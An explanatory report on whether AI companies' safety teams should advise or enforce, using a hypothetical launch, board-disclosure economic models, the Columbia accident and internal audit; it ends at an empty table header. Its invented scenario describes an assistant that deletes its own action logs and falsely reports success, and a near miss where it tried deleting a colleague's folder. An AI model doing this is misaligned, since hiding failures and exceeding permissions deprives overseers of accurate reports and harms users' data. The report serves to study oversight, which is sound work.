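# Safety teams, product teams and the flow of information inside AI companies

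## What safety teams and product teams are, and what passes between them

Companies that develop AI models usually have internal groups that test the models for dangerous behaviour, review releases and sometimes hold them back. In this report, "safety team" means any such group, including those with "preparedness" or "responsibility" in their names. A "product team" is a group that builds and ships a model or a feature, and the term also covers research groups whose models the safety team reviews. A safety team learns much of what it knows about a model from the people who built it. Some critics hold that those people share less once the safety team starts to police them. There is little direct evidence on this from inside AI companies, and most of the relevant research comes from other fields, such as auditing and laboratory inspection.

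In a hypothetical launch, a company is a week away from releasing an assistant that can operate a customer's computer. An engineer on the product team runs a routine test 400 times. In three of the runs, the model fails its task, deletes the log of its own actions and reports that the task succeeded. She runs the test another 100 times and sees nothing odd. The company's launch review, a check that a model or feature must pass before release or internal use, covers a fixed list of tests that doesn't include this one. The sales department has promised the release date to a large customer. The engineer and her manager have to decide whether to tell the safety team.

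The product team may honestly think that there is nothing to tell, especially if a deadline gives them reason to treat 100 clean reruns as an all-clear. But if the problem really occurs in three of every 400 runs, or 0.75 per cent, the chance that 100 fresh runs all come out clean is 0.9925 to the power of 100, about 47 per cent. The clean rerun therefore only about doubles the odds that the problem was a glitch that has gone away. A safety team that had seen deleted logs in another model might know where to look next.

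Besides the test result, the safety team would want to hear from these people about near misses, launch plans and private doubts. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose that a month earlier, during internal use, the same model tried to delete a colleague's folder and only a permission setting stopped it. (The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*, ties the term to "serious incidents", and a lost folder would probably fall below that bar.) Launch plans matter because they change what a result means. On Monday somebody added access to the customer's email to the release, and a model that hides its failures can do more damage with that access. The engineer has also thought for weeks that the company's standard tests are too easy for this model, but she has not written that down.

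A reviewer would have to obtain these kinds of information in different ways. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts what an internal auditor may need into four categories: structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, control designs), operational (incident records, staff interviews) and technical (evaluations, logs, code). A reviewer with access to technical and operational records could find the three bad runs and the near miss without anybody's help, provided that somebody recorded them. The reviewer could learn of the doubt only by interviewing the engineer, who might choose not to mention it. If product staff do share less with an enforcer, then, the enforcer should lose the most information about doubts and half-made plans, and the least about whatever a system logs automatically.

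### Enforcing and advising

What the engineer expects to happen next depends on the safety team's role. In an enforcement role, the team checks compliance, reports breaches, and can block work or impose penalties. In an advisory role, it helps the product team find and fix risks but cannot block work or impose penalties. An adviser who heard about the deleted logs might spend two days with the engineer looking for the cause. An enforcer might do the same, then postpone the release or tell executives that the product team had withheld the result since Tuesday.

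Real teams mix the roles, and a team may have only some of the powers of enforcement. It may be able to stop a launch, for example, but have no say over anyone's bonus or career. Companies differ in who makes the final decision. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares several companies' published frameworks on this point. Whether product staff experience a postponed launch as a penalty is an empirical question, but they probably do when a customer has been promised a date.

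A company also has to decide where to place its safety staff. A central safety team reviews the product teams' work from outside. Embedded safety staff work inside the product teams and share their meetings and deadlines. A company can also keep a central team and name a contact in each product team who passes information between the two teams.

Outside AI, Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, found three arrangements close to these:

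- The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, has a board of independent technical experts that meets once or twice a year to attack the engineers' designs. The board also sets reserves of money and time, from 10 to 20 per cent for a simple extension of an earlier mission up to 50 to 75 per cent for an entirely new component, and the laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that could not cover them.
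- Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, has a small central group that runs dozens of workshops a year. Employees rate risks there by anonymous vote, and each major risk gets an "owner" in the business, which is roughly a local contact.
- JP Morgan Private Bank put risk managers next to the line managers whose trades they question, and had them report both to those managers and to a central risk function.

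Kaplan and Mikes explain the differences by how fast the risks change. The physics of a spacecraft doesn't change between meetings, while one deal can alter a bank's position in an afternoon. An assistant that gains access to email four days before release looks more like the bank, which is a point in favour of embedding. But they warn that embedded staff may "go native" and become deal makers instead of deal questioners. This is generally called capture, where a reviewer comes to judge as the reviewed group would wish. Their evidence is a set of cases from field research, which can show that an arrangement works somewhere but not that it works better than the alternatives.

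### The Three Lines Model

Many companies outside AI divide risk work according to the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The people who run an activity are responsible for its risks (the first line), other people help them with those risks and check on them (the second line), and internal audit checks whether the whole arrangement works and reports to the board (the third line). The IIA stresses that the lines are roles and not departments, so one team or even one person can have both first-line and second-line duties.

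In the invented launch, the product team is the first line. It has the first responsibility for deciding what to do about the deleted logs, and it keeps that responsibility after the safety team gets involved. The safety team is the second line, which the IIA says provides "support, monitoring, and challenge". Internal audit would ask why the launch review had a fixed list that missed the test, and would report the answer to the board. It would probably not examine the three bad runs.

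So the model does not settle whether a safety team should advise or enforce. It puts helping and checking in the same line, the second, and leaves the company to manage the tension between them. A veto fits poorly in that line. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, counts a company's legal and compliance team as second line only if it has no decision power; if the team is itself responsible for ensuring compliance, it belongs to the first. By the same reasoning, a safety team that can block a launch shares responsibility for the launch. A separate reporting line does not make the team independent in the strict sense either, since second-line roles are, in the IIA's words, "never fully independent from management". Only internal audit is independent in that sense, and Schuett notes that people in other industries often complain that it steps in too late, which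 is a serious drawback when a launch is a week away.

Schuett placed research and product leads in the first line of an AI company and its risk, legal and compliance teams in the second. He was wary of adding technical safety teams to the second line because they rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. The EU's Code has since adopted much the same division. A company that signs the Code can meet its commitment on responsibilities by assigning ownership of risks to executives such as the heads of research or product, support and monitoring to an executive who runs neither, assurance to someone such as a chief audit executive, and oversight to a board committee. The commitment on resources covers staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge".

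Schuett found no good studies of whether the model reduces risk, although in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. One criticism he collects is that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. In the invented case, the safety team could find every test on the list in order and approve the release without ever hearing about the logs.

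### The claim as a chain

*How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012), a work on industrial safety, states the worry about enforcement clearly. It warns that a safety office is at great risk of becoming "information-limited", because managers who see its work as a threat can exclude it from real decisions, keep it away from the actual work and leave it to tabulate irrelevant counts. David Woods, who studies how people and organisations handle risk, advised the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. His claim applies to an AI company in the following steps.

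1. The safety team gains the power to penalise a product team or its members.
2. Product staff come to expect that disclosure will cost them something.
3. They disclose less, or they disclose later.
4. The safety team, knowing less, judges the risk worse.
5. Harm follows that a better-informed team would have prevented.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Hydro One ties much of its investment budget to the risks that a project would reduce, and Kaplan and Mikes report that managers there learned to overcome their habit of hiding risks because they wanted the funding. The people who judged their proposals had power over them, but disclosing risks helped the managers get money. What staff expect therefore depends on what the company rewards and punishes, as well as on who has power over them.

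Reporting information late can be as damaging as withholding it, and it is harder to detect. If the engineer reports the deleted logs on the morning of the release, the report still counts as a disclosure, even though the safety team no longer has time to run any tests. The fourth link fails if the safety team can find the same facts in logs or through its own tests. The fifth fails if the executives would have launched anyway.

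Woods wants a safety office to keep its power. He says it should be independent, involved, informed and informative, with its own funding and a say in everyday decisions such as granting waivers from technical standards, and he admits that these requirements conflict. The argument in his chapter is based on accident investigations and theory, not on measurements of how much people disclosed before and after a safety office gained authority.

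### Withheld, overruled and unexamined information

Suppose the assistant ships, deletes a customer's records and sends a message that all is well. This could have happened for several different reasons. The product team may have known about the three runs, but nobody told the safety team, in which case the information was withheld. The safety team may have heard about them, asked for a delay and been overruled. Or nobody may have run the test, in which case the information was unexamined.

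Each of these failures calls for its own remedy. If people withhold information, the company can make it easier to speak up or let the safety team look for itself. A veto would not help a team that never heard of the problem. If executives keep setting aside the team's warnings, the team needs more authority or a route to the board, rather than friendlier relations with engineers. If nobody looked for the problem, the company needs more tests and people with the time to run them.

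These categories are harder to apply in practice than in theory. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) gives several hypothetical examples. Developers might not test for certain capabilities, which is clearly the unexamined case. The people who build a model often evaluate it too, and they might play down a worrying result, "consciously or not", so the safety team can miss something that nobody meant to hide. In another example, an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer has been overruled, but if the threat works, the safety team never hears about the concern, so from its side the information has been withheld.

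A little arithmetic shows how the failures relate. For a launch that is in fact dangerous, the chance that the safety team gets it stopped is

P(stop) = g × d × j × w

where g is the chance that somebody gathers the crucial information, d the chance that it then reaches the safety team in time, j the chance that the team judges it rightly, and w the chance that its judgement wins. A low g means unexamined information, a low d withheld information and a low w an overruled team. Capture shows up as a low j. Enforcement is supposed to raise w. The critics' claim is that it lowers d, and j as well if what does arrive is partial.

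With invented numbers, and with g at 0.8 and j at 0.9, an advisory team that hears of 90 per cent of problems and wins half of its arguments stops about 32 per cent of dangerous launches. An enforcing team that hears of only 60 per cent but wins 90 per cent of its arguments stops about 39 per cent. The enforcing team loses its advantage only when it hears of fewer than 50 per cent of problems. Enforcement could therefore be the better arrangement even if every link in the chain holds, depending on how far disclosure drops. The formula leaves out some things that matter, including risks that a product team fixes with an adviser's help before anyone considers stopping the launch, and extra tests that a product team runs because a launch review requires them.

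There are roughly four views on how safety teams and product teams should relate. Some people think a safety team should mainly advise, because product teams withhold information from an enforcer. Others want an independent safety team that can stop a launch, because executives under commercial pressure can ignore advice. A third group would keep enforcement but separate incident reporting from discipline, so that whoever receives a report of a near miss cannot punish the person who sent it. A fourth group would give reviewers a right of access to records and staff, and protect employees who report a concern, so that oversight does not depend on goodwill.

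## The case that enforcement makes product teams withhold information

People who think a safety team should mainly advise can draw on Woods's chapter on safety organisations, which comes from accident research, and on a family of mathematical models of company boards from economic theory. In these models, a chief executive decides how much to tell directors who can help her but can also overrule her. This work explains why a sensible and fairly honest product team might withhold information, but none of it measures how much people disclose.

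### Cold water and an empty gun

After the Columbia accident, US congressional staff wanted to check NASA's plans for its safety office, and they asked Woods how to design one. He began by explaining why the job is hard. A safety office that does its work properly asks questions that hold up production, which he calls the "cold water". Managers then ask the office what they should do about the problem, given their deadline and budget, and it has little to contribute, which he calls the "empty gun". Because the office slows people down without helping them, they eventually sideline it.

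In the hypothetical launch, the safety team would ask for a postponement because of the three bad runs. If nobody on the team can work out why the model deletes its logs, the product manager would learn that telling them delays her launch by two weeks and gets her no help in return. Next time, she might well wait until after the release to tell them.

Woods also describes a cycle. Just after an accident, the safety office feels bold enough to put safety ahead of production. Then memories fade, production pressure returns and safety margins erode again, as he says happened at NASA before both the Challenger and the Columbia accidents. On this account, a safety team that relies on its power to stop things will lose that power over time. It may also lose access to information, if people told it things only because they had to.

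His four requirements for a safety office (independent, involved, informed and informative) are meant to avoid this problem, but they conflict with one another. An independent office challenges what senior managers believe about risk, and its leaders answer to somebody outside the normal chain of command. An involved office takes part in everyday decisions, such as readiness reviews and rulings on what counts as an anomaly. To be informed, the office has to actively find out how people do the work, which may differ from how managers imagine it. To be informative, it has to use that knowledge to advise on where to spend money and effort.

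An independent safety office delivers unwelcome news, and Woods expects that senior managers will at times try to dominate it. Placing the office within top management doesn't solve this, since that can cut it off from operations and leave it with even less information. The office can regain that information by taking part in operations, but only if line managers see it as a constructive participant. Woods thinks the best possible relationship is one of "constructive tension".

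The best support for the advisory position is Woods's point that the first signs of trouble are always uncertain and open to innocent explanations. He cites research in which skilled weather forecasters came to work looking for the unsettled part of the day's weather and investigated small discrepancies that usually turned out not to matter. Three odd runs in 400 are a sign of this kind. An engineer who expects trouble for voicing a suspicion about them can drop it without breaking any rule.

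Woods compares safety margins to a shared fishery, which everybody depletes a little for good short-term reasons. The usual remedy is a central authority that makes people hold back. But the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that command-style arrangements worked poorly for such resources, and that several centres with overlapping authority, helped by trust and reciprocity, could manage them well. This is only an analogy, and it doesn't favour a safety team without power, because each of Ostrom's centres has some authority. Woods's cure for the empty gun is to give the safety office a budget large enough to help the line teams directly, for example by paying for training in how to respond to anomalies. An AI company could similarly let its safety team lend out engineers and computing power. The chapter therefore argues against a team that can only block, but it supports a purely advisory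 team less than critics of enforcement might wish.

### A board that both advises and monitors

Woods doesn't say how much enforcement is too much. Adams and Ferreira derive an answer for company boards in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005). In their model, the chief executive knows things that the directors don't. If she shares them, the board gives her better advice but also overrules her more often.

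The company has to choose a project, which the model represents as a number y. The best project for the shareholders is ε, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and they lose (y − ε)² if the company chooses something else. The executive would prefer ε − g, where g is her bias. (This g has nothing to do with the g in the earlier formula for stopping a dangerous launch.) She also receives a control benefit b if she makes the choice herself. It stands for the satisfaction of being in charge and for the standing she would lose with her subordinates, and with future employers, if people learned that the board had overruled her. Her payoff is therefore

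−(y − ε + g)² + b

if she keeps control, and the same without b if the board takes over. For an AI company, one can think of y as the amount of testing and safeguards before a launch. The right amount is ε, and the product lead wants slightly less.

At the start nobody knows ε. The executive then learns which set of projects is relevant, a fact that Adams and Ferreira label θ. The board can use its own expertise to find ε only if it also knows θ, because otherwise it doesn't know where to look. In the invented launch, the deleted logs correspond to θ, because with them the safety team would know where to apply what it has learned from other models.

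Events then unfold in this order:

1. The executive decides whether to reveal θ. With probability c she is the only one who knows it, and otherwise the board finds it out unaided.
2. The board decides how hard to monitor, which here means trying to take over the decision. It succeeds with probability π, at a cost to itself of π²/2I. The board's independence, I, runs from 0 to 1, and a more independent board finds it cheaper to confront the executive.
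3. If the board succeeds, it chooses the project. If it fails, it gives advice and the executive chooses.

Two variances measure what the advice is worth. Without useful advice, the executive's uncertainty about ε is σM² = 1/12, or about 0.0833. With advice from a board that knows θ, it falls to σε². It doesn't fall to zero, because the board knows that she will choose g too low and is tempted to exaggerate in the other direction, so she discounts what it tells her. The board can credibly tell her only which of N intervals contains ε. N is the smallest whole number that is at least −½ + ½√(1 + 2/g), and the remaining variance is

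σε² = 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3.

If g = 0.05, the expression for N gives 2.70, which rounds up to 3, and the board can tell the executive only whether ε is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The variance is 0.0093 + 0.0067, or about 0.0159. Even this vague advice removes about four fifths of her uncertainty.

### The disclosure condition

A board that knows θ gains σε² + g² by taking over, because it removes both the remaining uncertainty and the executive's bias. Given its costs, it chooses π = I(σε² + g²). A board that doesn't know θ can remove only the bias, so it chooses π = Ig². Disclosure therefore raises the chance that the board overrules the executive by the difference, Iσε².

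The executive weighs three things. Better advice is worth σM² − σε² to her. If the board does take over, it will at least choose with better information, which is worth Iσε² × σε². Against this she sets the extra risk of losing control, Iσε² × b. She discloses if

σM² − σε² + Iσε²(σε² − b) ≥ 0.

When b is no larger than σε², this always holds. When b is larger, solving for I gives the greatest independence at which she still talks:

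I' = (σM² − σε²) / (σε²(b − σε²)).

With g = 0.05 and b = 5, the numerator is 0.0674 and the denominator is 0.0159 × 4.984, so I' is about 0.85. With b = 10, I' is about 0.42, so doubling the value the executive puts on control roughly halves the independence she will tolerate. If b is below about 4.25, the threshold reaches 1 and she confides even in a fully independent board.

In this model, the executive has one fact and reveals it only to boards up to the threshold, so disclosure stops abruptly. In a company with hundreds of engineers and many kinds of information, disclosure would probably decline gradually.

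The values of b in this example are also very large. All the advice is worth only 0.067 to the executive, so a b of 5 is more than 70 times as much. She has to value control that highly before she stays silent, because disclosure hardly changes her chance of keeping it. Even a fully independent board overrules her only 0.25 per cent of the time if it doesn't know θ and 1.84 per cent if it does. Disclosure could matter much more in a launch review. Suppose that reporting the deleted logs raises the chance of a postponement by 50 percentage points. By the same reasoning, and ignoring the small middle term, a product lead would stay silent as soon as control was worth more than twice as much to her as the help. The facts a safety team most needs to hear are likely to be those that change its decision most, and by this logic product teams have the most reason to withhold them.

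### How independent the board should be

The shareholders choose the board's independence, I, knowing how the executive will respond. If I' is at least 1, they choose a fully independent board and she still talks. If I' is below 1, they can either appoint a friendlier board, with I set at I', to keep her talking, or appoint a fully independent board and accept her silence. In Adams and Ferreira's model, full independence can therefore be best either when the executive would talk to a fully independent board anyway or when the board would have to be too friendly to keep her talking.

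With g = 0.05 and b = 10, the paper's formulas imply that accepting the executive's silence is right only if the board would learn θ without the executive's help in more than 99.7 per cent of cases. This argument for friendliness is weaker than it looks, because enforcement achieves almost nothing in this example, even when it works perfectly. Moving from a board that never monitors to a fully independent board that knows θ cuts the shareholders' expected loss by only 1.8 per cent, so they lose little by giving up some enforcement. In the earlier example of dangerous launches, where enforcement raised the share of arguments the safety team won from half to nine tenths, a company could lose a good deal of disclosure and still be better off with enforcement.

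The model shows that the trade-off can exist among rational people, without malice or panic, but not how large it is in a real company. Adams and Ferreira concede that the model's implications about how much managers tell their boards would be difficult to test.

### Separating the adviser from the monitor

In Germany and several other countries, large companies have two boards. Adams and Ferreira adapt their model to this arrangement by having a management board advise the executive and a supervisory board monitor her. The management board can't overrule her, so the disclosure condition reduces to σM² − σε² ≥ 0, which always holds, and she tells that board everything. Separating the roles therefore lets shareholders make the supervisory board fully independent without making the executive less candid.

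This result has a price, though. The executive tells the supervisory board what she knows only if b is no larger than σε², and in the worked example b is several hundred times larger. The adviser must also keep her secrets, because if the two boards shared everything they would amount to one board. The monitor therefore has to discover θ for itself, which it does with probability 1 − c, and otherwise it leaves her alone. A friendly single board always knows θ but monitors at only a fraction I' of full strength. When I' is below 1, separation is better for the shareholders only if

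1 − c ≥ I'.

The monitor has to find things out on its own at least 42 per cent of the time when b = 10, and at least 85 per cent when b = 5. When b is between σε² and about 4.25, a single board does strictly better than two, because the executive will talk to it anyway and it can use the same information for both purposes.

An AI company copying this design would have advisers whom engineers could consult in confidence and a separate team with the power to block releases. The blocking team would need its own tests and its own access to logs, or it would know too little to decide what to block. It might also be hard to keep what the advisers learn from reaching the blocking team. In the economic model, a secret the adviser keeps costs the shareholders some money. But an adviser who learned in confidence that an AI model was likely to injure people could hardly keep that from the only colleagues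 able to stop its release.

Adams and Ferreira also work out whom to appoint to each board. The best adviser fully shares the executive's bias, so that neither has a reason to distort what they tell the other, and the best monitor shares none of it. If this also holds inside AI companies, the adviser a product team finds most useful would be a poor judge of whether to launch.

### From the boardroom to the launch review

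The parts of the model correspond to parts of an AI company roughly as follows.

| In the model | In an AI company | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Product team | Any one of many engineers may talk |
| Board | Safety team | A board has final legal authority, and a safety team may not |
| Bias g | Wish to launch sooner or with fewer safeguards | Some engineers want more caution than the safety team |
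| Control benefit b | Freedom to set the date and content of a launch | It may also include bonuses and promises to customers |
| Independence I | How cheaply the safety team can confront a product team | It depends on budgets, pay and support from the top |
| Shareholders | Executives who set up the safety team | They may share the product team's bias |

There is a little evidence on what product teams might gain by hiding weak results. The product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), who worked on generative AI, tended to adopt responsible practices that didn't slow development or need approval from more senior managers. AI companies also have an incentive to hide weak results from outsiders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards.

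The mapping seems weakest in assuming that the executive wants the advice. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation where a governance team offered active coaching on responsible AI and most practitioners ignored it. One developer would use the team's assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. If a product team puts no value on advice, the numerator of I' is zero, so I' is zero too. A safety team with even a slight power to overrule would then hear nothing, and giving up most of that power would gain it nothing. The friendly approach works only for advisers whose advice the product team values.

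The executive in the model also decides only once, while a product team deals with the same safety team at every launch and can learn whether early disclosure leads to two days of help or a public argument. The product team can disclose part of the truth or disclose it late, whereas the executive either reveals θ or doesn't.

### Punishing silence

In a footnote, Adams and Ferreira address the objection that a company could simply punish people who withhold information. For simplicity, they assume that contracts that do this are not optimal. Directors spend limited time on the company and may not know what to ask for, and sometimes the executive has nothing to report. If that happens often enough, punishing silence isn't worthwhile.

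The assumption is less convincing for an AI company than for a board. A safety team works full time, and if the company stores its test runs, nobody can later deny that the bad ones happened. A rule against withholding recorded results therefore seems quite enforceable. It would be less effective at getting people to share doubts they never wrote down.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) identifies a different problem. In its model, firms decide whether to pay to find out how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can test its products, publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers only partly distrust its silence, because they can't tell whether it found something bad or never tested. When disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests must also reveal bad results, so testing is worth less to it and fewer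 firms test. Either rule can be better for society, at least when firms are not strictly liable for the harm they cause.

In an AI company, punishing teams for withholding information could therefore lead them to avoid collecting it. A manager who knew that she must report any deleted logs might prefer that nobody run that test 400 times. Adams and Ferreira's model leaves out this response because it assumes that the executive learns θ at no cost.

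But the argument supports the advisory side less than it seems to. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies never reveal bad news voluntarily. The only advantage of voluntary disclosure is that customers hear more good news, while a safety team mainly wants to hear the bad news. Extra private testing would help the safety team's cause only if the product team quietly fixed the problems it found, and in the basic model a product's risk cannot change.

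They also point out that compulsory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate the testing. Real rules have gaps. American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattresses against 30 minutes of flame but not for toxic smoke. The fixed list in the invented launch review has the same kind of gap, but a safety team can at least change its list overnight or run the missing test itself.

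### When a tougher reviewer learns more

Later models complicate this argument, and some strengthen the case against enforcement. *Words Speak Louder Without Actions* (Levit 2019) reverses the flow of information: the overseer knows something and wants to persuade a manager who likes to overinvest. If the overseer can step in afterwards, at some loss to itself, the manager starts with a larger project than he wants and expects the overseer to cut part of it. The overseer then has more reason to exaggerate bad news, and the manager has more reason to disbelieve it. The effect is strongest when the overseer loses little by stepping in or when the manager's bias is severe. A product team that expected the safety team to trim its launch might likewise ask for access to email, files and calendars in the hope of keeping two of them, and treat every warning as a bargaining position. Enforcement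 would then reduce the safety team's influence as an adviser, as well as the information it received.

Advisers can threaten an executive too. Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, distinguish monitors, directors who uncover what the executive already knows, from advisers, who discover something new. A board full of advisers has less need of the executive and may make the decision itself. Some fairly biased executives therefore prefer more monitors than the shareholders would choose, because they would accept scrutiny to keep control of the decision. They may also choose complex projects to preserve their advantage in knowledge. A product team might similarly prefer an inspector to an adviser who ends up designing the product.

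Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016), in *Biased Boards*, study boards that can investigate for themselves. They find that the executive tells a friendly board more, while an antagonistic board investigates harder. By "friendly" they mean that the board partly shares the executive's taste for large projects, whereas Adams and Ferreira mean that it is reluctant to confront her. A friendly board can be the better choice when the executive is very well informed and the board can't commit in advance to how it will respond to each report. If her information is poor, or if the board can make that commitment, the best board is neutral or somewhat antagonistic. Product teams surely know more than safety teams about their own code and plans, but they may know little more about how a new model will behave, so the case for a sceptical investigator is stronger there.

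With the board's friendliness held fixed, committing in advance to a response also improves communication, because the executive knows what her report will lead to. An AI company could try this by announcing beforehand that a deleted log will lead to a three-day investigation, not an automatic cancellation. In a shorter account of *Biased Boards*, Baldenius, Meng and Qiu add that shareholders can encourage candour by giving the executive a larger stake in the company. They mention the OpenAI board's brief removal of its chief executive as an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship.

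Good communication can reduce independent checking. In *Board Fiduciary Duty, Communication, and Compensation*, Lin Qiu models directors who value communication more than the shareholders do, because it saves them the work of investigating. *When Cracking Down on CEO Pay Backfires* (Daniels School of Business, 2026) calls this the board's "quiet life" incentive and explains that directors monitor less when they can learn what they need from the executive. A safety team on excellent terms with a product team might similarly run fewer tests of its own. But Qiu also finds that stricter legal duties can lead directors to gather less information when the executive's interests conflict severely with the shareholders', because the rules disrupt the pay arrangements that had kept the directors working.

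*Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024) presents the most serious theoretical challenge to the advisory view. In its model, the executive starts without the crucial information about a novel project and decides what to collect, and the board sees the result. In a simple example with invented numbers, a project's true value is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Only projects above 0 are worth doing, but the executive wants to do everything above −0.5. She designs a test with a single pass mark, and the board learns only whether the project passed.

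If she sets the mark at −0.5, passing projects are worth 0.25 on average. A neutral board, which approves anything with a positive expected value, approves them all, including the bad ones between −0.5 and 0. A mildly cautious board that requires an average of 0.25 does no better. But a board that requires 0.5 forces her to raise the mark to 0, so that only good projects pass. The tougher board gets more useful information because a weak test would no longer persuade it. In this model, a board that leans towards expansion is never the best choice.

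The disagreement with Adams and Ferreira is about whether product teams already have the important facts or decide which facts to find out. The engineer already knows about the three bad runs and could keep them to herself, so the fear of enforcement matters. But when a team chooses tests for a new model, it is deciding what to find out, and a reviewer who is hard to satisfy may improve that choice.

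When a project is routine and the board can see its exact value, a tough board that insists on 0.5 also rejects good projects worth between 0 and 0.5. Gregor and Michaeli show that a board can avoid this if it is able to commit in advance. It can be neutral, require an average of 0.5 from novel projects and accept any routine project worth more than 0. An AI company could do the equivalent by announcing a demanding standard of evidence for new kinds of model and a lighter one for small updates, before any product team has designed its tests.

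## The case for an independent safety team that can stop a launch

A safety team can know everything it needs to about a model and still fail to prevent a harmful launch because somebody more senior decides to go ahead. People who want an independent safety team with the power to stop a launch worry most about this failure. They argue that an adviser without that power changes little once following the advice requires a sacrifice, and that product teams have a practical reason to consult a team whose approval they need, even if they dislike that team.

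Suppose the engineer in the hypothetical launch reports the deleted logs at once, and the safety team asks for two weeks to find the cause. If the team can only advise, it has to persuade an executive who has promised a date to a large customer, and it has just three odd runs and a suspicion to support its request. If the release needs the team's signature, the executive has to persuade the team to let it go ahead. The product manager then also has a reason to share the logs early, since an unresolved question in the last week could delay the launch.

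### The Columbia accident

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its August 2003 report that engineers had asked three times during the flight for images of the wing and that managers had not pursued the requests. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but mostly went along with the analysis. They depended on the shuttle programme for money, and the people they were supposed to challenge had more data and more analysts.

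The board also found that managers had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe, but those who were worried about the wing had to show that it was unsafe, which they couldn't do without the images. There had also been a near miss the previous October, when foam from the same part of the tank came off during a flight. Managers chose not to class it as an in-flight anomaly, and the deadline for explaining it slipped until after Columbia's flight.

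The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority with the following powers, among others:

- to set technical standards and be the only body that could waive them
- to run the system for reporting hazards
- to decide what counted as an anomaly
- to verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch

The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly, and it wanted the authority to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

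In an AI company, a safety team with these powers would control the list of tests in the launch review, and only that team could grant an exception. It would also decide whether three bad runs in 400 were an anomaly, so the product manager could not dismiss them as a glitch. The proposal partly addresses Woods's complaint about the "empty gun", because the team would do its own technical work as well as saying no.

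The board was studying one agency in hindsight, so it could show that a dependent safety office had failed, but not that an independent one would have succeeded. NASA's later history is mixed. In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because of the risk from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went well. The objections had at least reached the top of the agency and gone on the record, which was an improvement on 2003.

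### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Even a safety team with a veto may be reluctant to use it, and somebody has to notice if that happens. Schuett argues that AI companies need internal audit for this kind of check. Internal auditors report to the board, which can block a launch, rather than blocking launches themselves.

Directors usually work part time and rely on what executives tell them. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. He cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett doesn't claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

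A second use of audit is to check whether companies keep their promises to pause. By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all committed in published safety frameworks to pausing if their safeguards were too weak for a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who assess the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, challenge convenient interpretations and interview people to find out whether compliance is more than a formality. They could also check the tests, for example by using early results to predict later ones.

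Anthropic's record shows why an outside check might help. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the policy's first year. For instance, it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the risk was minimal and relaxed a rule it had broken, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It also concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. These decisions may have been reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but the company was judging its own breaches.

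Schuett concedes that internal audit has three important limits:

- It adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He regards such a delay as good for society and perhaps for the company, since rushed releases are expensive too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.
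- Senior managers can capture it. They often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so Schuett wants outside auditors and testers as well. (Evidence on capture comes later.)
- It depends on individuals. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, so companies would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

He also draws on research about audits of computer systems, which lists honest communication and mutual trust among the conditions for a good audit. He notes that some AI companies seem to have a divide between product and safety teams that would make such trust harder to build. The case for audit therefore faces the same problem that the advisory side raises, because auditors can demand documents but learn more from people who are willing to explain them.

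The evidence that audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These associations are weak evidence, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

### Who decides at six AI companies

Published frameworks show how far companies have moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detailed account of who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed the most. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* are much briefer about decisions.

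| Company and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who may overrule | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
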